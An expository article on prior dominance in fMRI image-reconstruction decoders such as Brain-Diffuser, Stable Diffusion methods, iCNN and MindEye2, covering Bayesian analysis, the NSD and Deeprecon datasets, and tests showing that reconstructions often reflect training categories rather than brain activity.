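# Prior Dominance in Generative Decoding: When Reconstructions Reflect Training Data Rather Than Activations

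## How a generative decoder turns activity into images or text

A generative decoder is a program that turns recorded activity from a brain or an artificial neural network into an image or text meant to show what the activity represents. In the best-studied case, a volunteer looks at photographs inside a brain scanner, and the decoder produces pictures of what the volunteer saw from the recordings alone. Early decoders could produce only very simple pictures. In 2008, Miyawaki and colleagues recovered patterns of ten by ten black and white squares. More recently, researchers have attached decoders to large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and the output now often looks like a photograph.

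An image generator trained on very large collections of photographs learns what they usually look like, and it can produce a sharp, plausible one from very little information. A decoder's prior is the probability it assigns to each possible output before it receives any activity. Prior dominance occurs when the prior determines most of an output's content and the activity hardly changes it. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that some widely cited brain reconstructions are largely spurious for reasons of this kind.

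### What fMRI records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, by detecting the change in blood oxygen when fresh blood flows to neurons that have become more active. The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small boxes called voxels, typically about two millimetres on a side, and records a value for each voxel every couple of seconds. One voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its value is a crude total. The blood response also lags behind the neurons by several seconds, so Shen, Horikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, shifted their recordings by four seconds. Researchers then usually condense the recording into the decoder's input, a list with one number per voxel for each picture, often covering some 15,000 voxels in the visual parts of the brain.

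A decoder learns from pairs, each made up of a picture and the brain activity it evoked. These pairs are slow to collect. Shen and colleagues scanned three people in sessions of up to two hours, spread over about ten months, to record responses to 1,200 different training photographs. Researchers also usually fit a separate decoder for each person, because the voxels of one brain have no exact counterparts in another. Image generators, by comparison, learn from collections of billions of captioned pictures.

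Researchers have often avoided training a large network directly on fMRI data because they have so few pairs, as Shen, Dwivedi and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Deep Image Reconstruction From Human Brain Activity*, although they do train one themselves. More commonly, researchers use networks already trained on ordinary images and fit only a simple model between the brain and those networks.

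### Translator, latent features and generator

Shirakawa and colleagues divide such a decoder into a translator, latent features and a generator. The translator uses the activity to predict the latent features, which are an intermediate numerical description of the picture. The generator then turns these features into an image.

Predicting latent features is more practical than predicting pixels directly. A colour photograph of 425 by 425 pixels consists of more than half a million numbers, and almost all of them change if the camera moves slightly. Good latent features have similar values for similar pictures, so a model with only a few thousand training examples can learn to predict them more easily.

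The translator is often a ridge regression. Suppose that researchers put the training activity in a matrix X, with a row for each picture and a column for each voxel, and the latent features of the same pictures in a matrix Y. Linear regression finds a matrix of weights W such that XW comes close to Y. When there are more voxels than pictures, infinitely many choices of W can reproduce the training features exactly, and most of them do so by fitting noise. Ridge regression settles the choice with a penalty. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a number that the researcher sets, and the solution is

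W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ gives smaller weights. If the researchers have first subtracted the averages from X and Y, smaller weights also pull every prediction towards the average of the training pictures. A ridge translator with a weak signal and a large λ therefore gives a bland, typical answer, where one might have hoped for an obviously broken one.

### Brain-Diffuser, from voxels to image

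One example of a generative decoder is Brain-Diffuser, which Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023) introduced in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*. One of its test photographs shows an airliner on a runway under a blue sky. The first volunteer's brain activity in response to this photograph is a list of 15,724 voxel values.

A ridge regression first converts those values into the latent features of a very deep variational autoencoder (VDVAE). An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into latent variables, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. The VDVAE arranges its latent variables in 75 layers, from coarse layout down to fine detail. Brain-Diffuser predicts only the 31 coarsest layers, which contain 91,168 numbers, because Ozcelik and VanRullen found that further layers made little difference. It draws the other 44 at random from the distribution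 that the VDVAE learned in its own training. The VDVAE's decoder then produces a 64-by-64-pixel image, a vague silhouette with roughly the right layout. The regression fits about 1.4 billion weights (91,168 features times 15,724 voxels) using 8,859 training photographs.

Two more ridge regressions predict features from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP is trained to make the features of a picture and its caption more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. As a result, the features mostly reflect what a picture shows, such as a giraffe or a tennis match, and contain less information about where things are in the frame. Brain-Diffuser predicts 257 vectors of 768 numbers for CLIP's image encoder and 77 vectors of the same length for its text encoder. During training, the text features come from captions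 that people wrote for the photographs. At test time, the translator has no caption and must predict the text features from brain activity alone.

The predicted features then go to the generator, a diffusion model named Versatile Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program takes the compressed version z₀ of a real image and mixes it with random noise ε,

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

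where aₜ shrinks as the step number t grows, so that later steps contain more noise and less image. A network learns to estimate ε from zₜ. Once it can do this, it can start from noise and remove a little at a time until an image appears that resembles its training data. Other information, such as a caption's CLIP features, can enter the network at every step and steer the result.

Brain-Diffuser starts this process partway through. It enlarges the blurry VDVAE image to 512 by 512 pixels, compresses it with Versatile Diffusion's own encoder and adds noise for 37 of 50 steps, which destroys much of the image but leaves traces of its layout. The diffusion model then removes noise for 37 steps, guided by the predicted CLIP features, with a weight of 0.6 on the image features and 0.4 on the text features. For the photograph of the airliner, the reconstructions for all four volunteers showed a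 commercial plane on a runway, facing the right way, though details of the plane and the background differed. Ozcelik and VanRullen trained only the three regressions and used every other component as already trained.

They also removed components one at a time, using the first volunteer's data, to see what each stage contributes. One score is the correlation between the pixels of the output and those of the original. Another is pairwise identification, which measures how often an output resembles its true target more than one other test image, so guessing gives 50%. The comparison used features from Inception V3, an image-recognition network. The blurry VDVAE images alone had a pixel correlation of 0.358 and an identification score of 77.0%. The full method had a lower pixel correlation, 0.305, but a higher identification score, 87.8%. When the diffusion model started from pure noise instead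 of the VDVAE image, identification was still 87.3% but pixel correlation fell to 0.143. So the layout comes mostly from the first stage, and the diffusion stage makes the content easier to recognise but slightly reduces pixel correlation.

### Stable Diffusion and iCNN

Takagi and Nishimoto published a simpler method the same year, in *High-Resolution Image Reconstruction With Latent Diffusion Models From Human Brain Activity*. They used Stable Diffusion as the generator, without further training. Stable Diffusion contains its own autoencoder, so they needed no VDVAE. One set of linear models predicts the autoencoder's compressed image, and another predicts the CLIP features of the caption. The method does not use CLIP image features. As in Brain-Diffuser, the compressed image supplies a rough starting point, which the diffusion model noises and then denoises under guidance.

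In a follow-up, *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) used the same design to produce text. Their first method gave somewhat blurred images, and they suspected that noise in the predicted CLIP features was the cause. They instead used brain activity to predict the image features that BLIP, a captioning model, normally computes from a photograph. A language model then wrote a sentence from those features. When this sentence replaced the predicted CLIP features as the guide for Stable Diffusion, average pairwise identification with Inception V3 rose from 74.3% to 85.8%. Part of the gain may arise because the language model writes a well-formed sentence even from noisy features, which gives the image generator the kind of input it had in training. For the same reason, readers of the caption cannot see the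 noise in the features.

An older method, which Shirakawa and colleagues call iCNN, works differently. It comes from Shen and colleagues and uses no diffusion model and no captions. Its latent features are the unit values of VGG19, a 19-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The early layers of such a network respond to local patterns such as edges, and the late ones to whole objects. The translator predicts the value of every unit in every layer. An optimisation procedure then adjusts a picture v until VGG19's response to it matches the predictions, by minimising

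Σₗ βₗ ‖Φₗ(v) − yₗ‖²

Here Φₗ(v) is the response of layer l to the picture, yₗ is that layer's response as decoded from brain activity, and βₗ balances the layers' contributions.

The iCNN translator is also linear, but Shen and colleagues used sparse regression rather than ridge regression, with at most 500 voxels for each unit. This difference affects what a decoder can predict. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) explains that ridge regression predicts all features from one shared set of voxels, while sparse regression can select different voxels for each feature.

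The iCNN method can be run with or without a learned prior. One version adjusts the pixels freely, while the other is limited to pictures that a separate generator network, trained on natural images, can produce. Human raters matched the reconstruction to the right photograph in 97.0% of trials with the generator and 96.0% without it. When the matching was done by pixel correlation, accuracy was lower with the generator, at 76.1% compared with 79.7%. Both differences are small but statistically significant.

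### The two main datasets

Brain-Diffuser and the Takagi and Nishimoto method were both developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Its eight volunteers looked at each photograph for three seconds and reported whether they had seen it before. The photographs came from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. Shen and colleagues collected the other dataset, Deeprecon, for their work on iCNN.

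| | NSD | Deeprecon |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 8 (Brain-Diffuser uses the 4 who completed all trials) | 3 |
| Responses per volunteer | about 30,000 | about 8,000 |
| Training pictures | 8,859 photographs in Brain-Diffuser's split, each shown up to 3 times | 1,200 ImageNet photographs, each shown 5 times |
| Test photographs | 982 in Brain-Diffuser's split, each shown up to 3 times | 50 from categories absent from the training set, each shown 24 times |
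| Artificial test images | none | 40 coloured shapes, each shown 20 times, and 10 letters, each shown 12 times |

NSD has far more training pictures than Deeprecon, but its test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs. Deeprecon's designers kept the object categories of the test photographs out of the training set and added test images of shapes and letters that resemble no training photograph. Success on Deeprecon is therefore better evidence that a decoder can handle something new. Deeprecon's test signal is also cleaner, because averaging its 24 responses to each picture reduces independent noise to about a fifth, while averaging NSD's three reduces it only to a little under three fifths. Deeprecon came without captions, so Shirakawa and colleagues paid crowd workers to write five for each training photograph before running the two diffusion methods on the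 dataset.

### Where the prior enters

A prior can enter these decoders through the translator's training pairs or the generator's pretraining. The translator's regressions learn which activity goes with the pictures in the training set, so the range of those pictures shapes what they predict for any new recording. The generators, Versatile Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, were pretrained on enormous collections of images, and they fill in whatever the latent features don't specify.

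The finished picture rarely shows whether the translator or the diffusion model introduced an error. Among the failures that Ozcelik and VanRullen report, a photograph of a monkey was reconstructed as a child, and other reconstructions added the sea to the background. In the monkey's case, the translator may have predicted features typical of people because people are common in the training photographs. Or it may have predicted vague features, which the diffusion model then turned into a child. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the predicted features or running an experiment that changes only one of the two parts.

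The generator's pretraining data may have included the test photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto found about 7% of their test images in LAION-5B, the collection from which Stable Diffusion's training images came. Their average identification score was 74.3% whether or not those images were included. This is good evidence that memorised copies did not produce the score, but it doesn't show how much ordinary photographic detail the generator adds to every output, since a generator can produce a plausible beach without having stored the one in the test set.

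The same pipeline can be applied to artificial networks. Horikawa and Kamitani recount in *Attention modulates neural representation to render reconstructions according to subjective appearance* that the core optimisation in iCNN was originally meant to reconstruct an image from the unit values that the image had produced in an artificial network. Shen and colleagues replaced those values with ones decoded from fMRI. For text, a translator can convert the activations of one language model into input for another, which then writes a description of them. Researchers can record an artificial network's activations exactly and as often as they like, so pairs are no longer scarce. However, the language model that writes the description still has a prior from its own training text.

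## What it means for a prior to dominate a reconstruction

Every decoder has a prior, and having one is not a fault. How much of an output comes from the prior depends on how informative the activity is, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, write it for brain decoding in roughly this form:

p(f | r) ∝ p(r | f) · p(f)

Here r is the recorded activity and f stands for the picture's features. The prior, p(f), describes how often each set of features occurs among pictures of the relevant kind, and it does not depend on brain activity. The likelihood, p(r | f), is the probability of the recorded activity if the picture had features f. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the posterior, p(f | r), the probability of each set of features given the recording.

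If every set of features is equally probable beforehand, the prior is flat and only the likelihood matters. Prior dominance comes from the opposite case, in which the recorded activity would have been equally probable whatever the volunteer was looking at. Then p(r | f) is the same for every f, it cancels in the rescaling, and the posterior equals the prior. A decoder that follows Bayes' rule still produces an output, but that output depends only on what seemed probable before the scan.

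Noisy recordings come close to this. Naselaris and colleagues treat fMRI noise as Gaussian, so that

p(r | f) ∝ exp(−½ (r − Hᵀf)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − Hᵀf))

where H holds the weights that predict each voxel's value from the features, and Σ describes how the voxel values vary when the volunteer sees the same picture repeatedly. As the noise grows, Σ⁻¹ shrinks and the exponent differs less and less from one f to another. The likelihood flattens, and the posterior drifts towards the prior.

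### A decoder with one feature

A single feature is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that f measures how open a scene is, and that across all pictures it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). The scanner supplies a measurement m, which equals f plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The posterior is then also Gaussian, with

mean = m / (1 + σ²) and variance = σ² / (1 + σ²)

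The factor 1/(1 + σ²) is the weight on the measurement. When the noise variance is 9, the weight is 0.1, so a reading of 4 decodes to 0.4. A reading of 4 is not unusual at this noise level, because readings have a standard deviation of about 3.2, mostly from noise. When the noise variance is 1/9, the weight is 0.9, and the same reading decodes to 3.6.

The mutual information between the measurement and the feature is how much the measurement reduces uncertainty about the feature on average. In this example it equals ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The noisy measurement provides about 0.08 bits and the clean one about 1.66.

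A regression translator arrives at the same weight without being given a prior. The slope of the best linear prediction of f from m is their covariance divided by the variance of m, which is again 1/(1 + σ²). So a translator trained on many noisy pairs pulls its predictions towards the average of the training pictures, even without a ridge penalty.

Exactly defined, the prior dominates a feature of a decoder's output when the ratio of two variances is close to zero. The first is the variance, across recordings, of the feature's average value for each recording. It is divided by the feature's variance under the prior. In the example, the decoded value has variance 1/(1 + σ²), so the ratio equals the weight, which is 0.1 for the noisy scanner and 0.9 for the clean one. Dominance is a matter of degree, with no natural cut-off. At a noise variance of 1, activity and prior count equally, and the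 measurement provides half a bit of information.

The definition applies to one feature at a time. In a reconstruction of an airliner, the presence of a plane may come from the activity, and the number of windows and the shape of the clouds from the prior. Dominance also depends on the decoder, not just the recording. A translator fitted on noisy recordings keeps its slope of 0.1 when researchers give it clean ones, so its outputs stay close to the average even though the activity now holds plenty of information.

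Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, similarly distinguish genuine read-out of imagined pictures from "prior-driven hallucination". In the latter, uninformative activity leads to features typical of a class, and the generator turns these into a photorealistic image.

### Posterior samples and posterior means

The posterior is a distribution, so a decoder that must show one picture has to reduce it. It can output the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible pictures weighted by their probability, or a sample, which is one picture drawn at random according to those probabilities. The two behave very differently as the signal weakens.

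Suppose that the test pictures come from the distribution that the prior describes, and that the posterior is correct. If a decoder draws one sample for each test recording, the pooled samples follow

∫ p(f | r) p(r) dr = p(f)

which is the prior, whatever the noise level. In the example, the posterior means have variance 1/(1 + σ²), the draws scatter around them with variance σ²/(1 + σ²), and the two always add up to 1. For photographs, this means that the samples would be as sharp and as varied with a hopeless scanner as with an excellent one. Someone who saw the collected outputs without the targets could not tell the scanners apart.

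The variance of the posterior means does change in the example, falling from 0.9 to 0.1 as the noise variance rises from 1/9 to 9. For an image, the posterior mean is an average of many possible pictures. If their edges lie in different places, the uncertainty is at least visible as blur.

| | Noise variance 1/9 | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the measurement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
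| Information in the measurement (bits) | 1.66 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Variance of posterior means | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Variance of pooled samples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of posterior mean with the true feature | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of a sample with the true feature | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average squared error of the posterior mean | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average squared error of a sample | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

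A sample is also less accurate. At a noise variance of 9, its average squared error is 1.8, while always guessing 0, without using the scan, would give an error of 1. A single sample contains only about 0.007 bits of information about the true feature, a tenth of what the measurement held, because the random draw obscures the rest. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) states the general rule, called the data-processing inequality, that processing a recording can preserve or lose information about the target but cannot add any. The exception is when information enters by another route, for instance when someone who knows the target selects the output.

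The drop in pixel correlation at Brain-Diffuser's diffusion stage fits this pattern. Identification accuracy rose at the same stage, but that stage also received CLIP features, a second set of predictions from brain activity.

Diffusion decoders of this type are not exact posterior samplers, however. The ridge translator supplies one set of predicted features without indicating how uncertain they are, and the diffusion model uses them as if an encoder had computed them from a real picture. Running the generator again with different starting noise therefore shows how much the picture can vary given those features, but not how wrong the features may be, so agreement among repeated outputs is poor evidence of a strong signal. In the noisy example, this would be like getting outputs bunched around 0.4 when the posterior's 95% range is about −1.5 to 2.3.

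### Early decoders with an explicit prior

In most current decoders, the prior is implicit and difficult to separate from the rest of the model. Some earlier decoders had a prior that researchers could replace. Their designers used Bayes' rule to invert an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a picture.

Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues (2009) did this for photographs in *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity*, using two encoding models. The structural model described a photograph through Gabor wavelets, small striped patches with a given position, angle and stripe width, and predicted activity in early visual areas. The semantic model used scene-category labels and predicted activity further forward in the brain. According to their 2011 review, the two models predicted voxel activity equally well, but in different groups of voxels.

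They then compared three priors. The flat prior treats all images as equally probable, so it adds nothing where the voxels carry no information. The sparse Gabor prior favours images that a small number of wavelets can describe. Photographs in general have this property, and the prior doesn't favour any particular object. The natural image prior allows only real photographs from a large collection, so every output is a photograph whatever the quality of the recording. They paired the structural model with each prior, and also paired both encoding models together with the natural image prior.

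The first three sets of pictures use the same structural model with different priors, so any difference between them must come from the prior. Naselaris and colleagues reported that prior information substantially affected the quality of the reconstructions, and the Gallant Lab, where they did the work, still presents the paper as an illustration of the prior's importance. The fourth combination adds the semantic model, which brings in signal from voxels that the structural model does not describe well. Changing the prior and adding the semantic model both improve the pictures, but only the semantic model makes them depend more on the brain. With both encoding models and the natural image prior, the reconstructions matched the originals in structure and scene category.

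*Apparatus and Method for Decoding Sensory and Cognitive Information from Brain Activity* (Gallant, Naselaris and colleagues, 2016), a patent from the same group, explains how a collection of pictures can serve as a prior. The decoder uses the encoding models to predict the brain activity for each picture in a large random sample, then ranks the pictures by how well the predictions match the recording. It can display the best match or average the top ten or hundred. The best match is sharp even if the recording is pure noise, because one picture always ranks first. The average is blurred wherever the top pictures differ.

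Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues (2011) extended the method to film in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies*, using a sample of natural movies as the prior. According to a description reproduced on the blog Isegoria, the library held 18 million seconds (5,000 hours) of random YouTube video and excluded the clips the volunteers had watched. The decoder averaged the 100 best-matching clips. xcorr's *Decoding fMRI activity evoked by natural movies* (2011), a blog post on the paper, interprets this average as a robust measure of the bulk of the posterior. The resulting films were smeared and ghostly, but the smearing usefully showed where the matching clips differed.

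An explicit prior can also have several peaks. Schoenmakers, Güçlü and colleagues (2015), in *Gaussian mixture models and semantic gating improve reconstructions from human brain activity*, reconstructed written characters with a prior made of several Gaussians, one for each category of character. A weak signal combined with a single Gaussian produces an average of all the characters, but a mixture can turn a signal just strong enough to indicate the category into a typical member of that category, which looks clean and specific. Their decoder could also use activity from higher visual areas to enforce the right category.

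### Conditions that resemble prior dominance

A reconstruction can use a prior without being dominated by it. Both scanners in the one-feature example use the prior N(0,1), but with the clean scanner, nine tenths of the variation in the true feature still reaches the output. A prior can also dominate when the calculation is correct. If the prior fits the test items and the noise variance is 9, a weight of 0.1 on the measurement gives the smallest average error.

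Ordinary noise is almost the opposite of prior dominance. If a decoder simply outputs its reading, with a weight of 1, its answers depend entirely on the recording and scatter widely when the same volunteer sees the same picture again. Posterior means under a dominant prior barely scatter because they stay near the centre of the prior, and this can look like reliability. Averaging repeated recordings helps in both cases, provided that researchers refit the decoder to the averages. If each recording has a noise variance of 9, averaging three, as NSD allows, raises the correct weight to 0.25, and averaging 24, as Deeprecon allows for its test photographs, raises it to 0.73.

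A generator may also have memorised some of its training images and reproduce them almost exactly. This is a separate problem from dominance, which depends on whether the activity determines which image appears, and a dominated decoder need not have memorised anything. The film decoder is an extreme example of reproduction because it builds every output from stored clips. Yet a choice among a million clips can carry up to about 20 bits, and if the activity determines the choice, the output depends heavily on the brain.

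Finally, the generator may be unable to produce the target. If a prior gives zero probability to a plain red square, the posterior probability is also zero, even with a perfect recording. By contrast, a prior like N(0,1), which gives every value some probability, has less influence as the noise falls. Researchers can test for an inexpressive generator with a recovery check, which runs the generator on the target's true latent features.

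### The case for a strong prior, and where it fails

When data are weak, it is right to rely on a strong prior. In the example, where the noise variance is 9, combining each reading with the prior gives an average squared error of 0.9. Leaving the prior out to avoid contaminating the measurement raises the error to 9. Similarly, Naselaris and colleagues note in their review that some features of natural scenes occur, or occur together, much more often than others, and that a prior reflecting this has a large influence on the quality of the result. They add that relatively few decoding studies had used an explicit prior.

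The advantage holds even with some mismatch. At that noise level, the decoder that uses the prior has a smaller expected error than the raw reading for any feature within about 3.3 standard deviations of the prior's mean, a range that includes nearly all items from the prior's distribution.

This argument is sound if the aim is to guess what the volunteer saw, but we learn less from it about what the activity contains. Always answering 0 gives an average squared error of 1 without a scanner, so the measurement accounts for only the last 0.1 of the improvement from 9 to 0.9. A reconstruction can therefore be close to its target mainly because the target was typical. A reader who treats the typical details as findings about this recording mistakes information the decoder already had for something the scan revealed.

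Such details are easy to misread. Shen and colleagues credit the natural image prior in their generator with giving the reconstructions semantically meaningful detail, yet human raters matched the pictures to their targets almost as often without the prior. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Kevin (2011) that linked to the film reconstructions noticed a shape that was "remarkably text-like without actually being text", and thought it made sense that reading would produce more distinct activity. That may be the cause, but an average of clips from a video library will also contain text-like shapes if several of the clips have captions, and we cannot tell from the reconstruction alone which explanation is correct. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a convincing output counts as evidence only to the extent that it would be less likely if the decoder had failed to recover the target.

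The defence also fails when the test items lie far outside the prior. Suppose the true feature is 4, a value that N(0,1) almost never produces. With a noise variance of 9, the decoder's average answer is 0.4 and its expected squared error is about 13, compared with 9 for the raw reading. The error can't be detected from the output alone, because 0.4 is an ordinary value under the prior. Shirakawa and colleagues found a notable drop in performance when they moved diffusion-based decoders from NSD to Deeprecon, whose training and test categories do not overlap.

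Zhang and colleagues describe decoders that search for the image maximising the likelihood times a natural-image prior, using an encoding model fitted while people looked at real pictures. Imagining a picture produces a weaker and coarser signal than seeing one, so the prior has more influence on the reconstruction. The researchers cannot see the imagined content, so they have to score the output against a substitute, such as a picture that the volunteer memorised earlier.

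Even when the prior fits well, reporting the noisy measurement as "0.4" rather than "0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.95" is misleading because it suggests a precision the result lacks. A single photorealistic image has the same defect in thousands of features. A decoder could draw many sets of latent features from the posterior and generate an image from each. If the posterior were accurate, features that varied as much across these images as they do under the prior would be ones about which the activity provided almost no information. Features common to all the images would still need to be compared with the prior, since a blue sky may appear in every image simply because most outdoor photographs have one.

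## Reconstructions that fall into the training categories

If a decoder's training photographs fall into a limited number of categories, a weak signal may produce a typical giraffe or tennis match, just as it can produce a typical character under Schoenmakers and colleagues' prior. Shirakawa and colleagues argue that this is largely how "text-guided" decoders succeed on NSD. They use the term for Brain-Diffuser and Takagi and Nishimoto's Stable Diffusion method, which both predict a caption's CLIP features from brain activity. They outlined the argument at a conference in May 2024, released a preprint the same year, and published it in *Neural Networks* in 2025.

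In their account, the translator works mainly as a classifier. It picks a category from its training data, and the diffusion model then generates a convincing example, a step they call hallucination. If they are right, the activity determines a reconstruction's category and the prior dominates its details.

The argument has three premises. NSD's test photographs closely resemble its training photographs, so a classifier alone could do well on them. The CLIP features predicted from brain activity don't identify the exact photograph the volunteer saw. When researchers remove a category from the training set, the translator assigns photographs from that category to others. Shirakawa and colleagues also found in a recovery check that the text-guided methods turned even true latent features into pictures with the right content but a different appearance.

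### Overlap between training and test photographs

Shirakawa and colleagues averaged the CLIP text features of each NSD photograph's five captions and mapped the averages onto a plane with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which tries to keep photographs with similar features close together. The map showed about 40 distinct clusters, each of which could be described by a single word, such as "airplane" or "giraffe". The training and test photographs overlapped considerably, more than Deeprecon's training and test sets did.

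UMAP can make clusters look more distinct than they are. It preserves near neighbours better than distances between groups, so it may show a gap where the density of the original features falls gradually. Shirakawa and colleagues used the settings recommended for finding clusters, although the default settings gave a similar structure. They chose 40 clusters by looking at the map. The number is therefore better read as a rough description than as a count of what NSD contains.

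In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) instead use the object annotations that come with NSD's MS-COCO photographs. These annotations cover 80 kinds of object in 12 broad groups, and one photograph can contain several. By their count, about half of the training photographs contain a person and more than a fifth contain an animal.

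Shirakawa and colleagues also compared the photographs using a measure of visual similarity called DreamSim. For each of several test photographs, they showed the five most similar training photographs. In NSD, these shared the test photograph's content and overall layout. In Deeprecon, even the closest training photographs looked substantially different. This comparison is the stronger evidence of overlap because it doesn't depend on captions or on UMAP. But it covers only selected examples, so it doesn't establish how many of NSD's 982 test photographs have a close match.

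Because of such matches, a decoder could do well on NSD without being able to reconstruct anything new. For example, a program could find the training recording most similar to the test recording and display the photograph that went with it. That photograph could have the right content and roughly the right layout. A good NSD reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of zero-shot reconstruction. But the overlap shows only that a decoder could succeed this way, and we need to examine the translator's predictions to find out whether it does.

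### Finding the true photograph among 8,860

Shirakawa and colleagues tested whether the features that Brain-Diffuser's translator predicted for the first NSD volunteer matched the photograph the volunteer saw better than similar photographs from the training set. For each test photograph, they correlated the predicted features with the true features of that photograph and of each of the 8,859 training photographs. A prediction counted as correct only if the photograph the volunteer saw had the highest correlation of the 8,860.

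Guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time, and the CLIP predictions, for both image and text features, succeeded almost 0%. The iCNN translator's predictions of features from intermediate layers of VGG19, made from the same volunteer's brain activity, did moderately well. So the recordings contain information that distinguishes a new photograph from thousands of old ones, and scanner noise alone can't explain CLIP's near-zero score.

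The reason CLIP did worse is less clear, because the comparison changes the regression as well as the features. The iCNN method uses sparse regression, while Brain-Diffuser uses ridge regression. The task may also be harder with CLIP features, since two photographs of giraffes can have very similar CLIP features even if they differ a lot in the local patterns that intermediate VGG19 layers respond to.

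The test is also severe. If a prediction is closer to the true photograph than to 99.9% of the training photographs, about nine training photographs are still closer, and the prediction counts as a complete failure. If some of those nine are near-matches of the kind found with DreamSim, the translator may have recovered a great deal about the photograph. The average rank of the true photograph would distinguish this near miss from a prediction unrelated to the target. A score of almost 0% shows that the CLIP predictions are not precise enough to identify a new photograph among many similar ones, but it doesn't show that they contain only a category.

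### Retrieval with contrastive decoders

A similar test with fewer candidates gives a very different impression of some newer decoders. *MindEye2* (Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, 2024) describes a decoder that learns from several volunteers. A separate ridge regression for each volunteer converts the voxel values into 4,096 numbers that have the same meaning for every volunteer, and a neural network predicts CLIP image features from those numbers. Contrastive training teaches the network's retrieval module to make the features it predicts from a recording more similar to those of the picture the volunteer saw and less similar to those of other pictures. MindEye, an earlier decoder from the same group, also has such a module.

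To test retrieval, Scotti and colleagues had each decoder identify which of 300 test photographs had evoked a given recording. They drew the other 299 candidates at random and repeated the procedure 30 times. They also ran the test in reverse, with the decoder picking the right recording out of 300 for a given photograph. The scores are averages over four NSD volunteers, and guessing would give 0.3%.

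| | Right photograph found among 300 | Right recording found among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| MindEye | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| MindEye2, with one hour of data from the test volunteer | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Scotti and colleagues point out that the test set contains many similar pictures, including 14 of zebras. When the target is a zebra, about four other zebras are usually among the candidates, so a decoder that finds the right one must have more specific information than the category.

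Suppose a decoder always picked the right cluster out of 40 but could only guess within it. On average, it would get one photograph right in each cluster, or at most 40 of the 300 (about 13%). This holds even if some clusters are much larger than others. To reach 98.8% by classification alone, a decoder would need nearly 300 categories, almost one for each photograph. Classification into 40 clusters therefore can't explain the retrieval scores of MindEye or MindEye2.

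Brain-Diffuser, one of the two methods Shirakawa and colleagues criticised, is much closer to the 13% limit. Its score of 18.8% suggests that its predictions contain a little information about the individual photograph, especially since it surely gets some categories wrong. The score is also compatible with the near-zero result in the 8,860-way test. If success fell in inverse proportion to the number of candidates, as chance does, 18.8% with 300 candidates would become about 0.6% with 8,860. This conversion is rough because the larger test uses training photographs as the competitors and the CLIP features may not be exactly the same.

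High retrieval scores don't measure how much of this information appears in the reconstruction. Choosing one of 300 candidates takes only about eight bits of information, and a photograph contains far more than that. MindEye2 also uses one module for retrieval and another to predict the features that go to the image generator, although both modules receive their input from the same network and train together.

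MindEye2's generator passes a recovery check. Scotti and colleagues trained it to reproduce a photograph from its CLIP image features, and they report nearly identical copies when they supply the true features. Features predicted from brain activity often produced distorted pictures, so the team refined each one with a standard version of Stable Diffusion XL, guided by a caption also predicted from brain activity. Human raters preferred the refined pictures 71.9% of the time, but pairwise identification with Inception V3 fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.4%. Refinement made the pictures more realistic without making them easier to identify, which fits the idea that the generator supplies much of the convincing detail.

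The retrieval test also can't show what a decoder does with an unfamiliar category, because NSD's training set contains plenty of zebras. A decoder could learn to distinguish the 14 test zebras by training on other zebras, yet fail on all of them if its training set had none. Scotti and colleagues acknowledge that they have demonstrated MindEye2 only on natural scenes like those in MS-COCO.

### Removing a category from training

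To test the translator on unfamiliar categories, Shirakawa and colleagues divided the UMAP map into 40 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. They removed one cluster at a time from the training set, refitted the translator and tested it on photographs from the missing cluster. Removing photographs also left the translator with less training data, so as a control they fitted it to a "naive" training set of equal size, which could still include photographs from the tested cluster.

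They counted the translator's prediction as correct if its features were closest to the average features of its own cluster. With 40 clusters, guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. In every cluster, accuracy was substantially lower with the hold-out than with the naive set, and it was often 0%. In the UMAP plot, many predictions moved from their original cluster into others. The control used the same number of photographs, so the loss must come from the missing kind of photograph.

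The predictions still often beat chance in pairwise identification. For example, a prediction for a skiing photograph might retain the snow and the outdoor setting but be closest to a different winter cluster. As in the 8,860-way test, the main score does not count such partial success.

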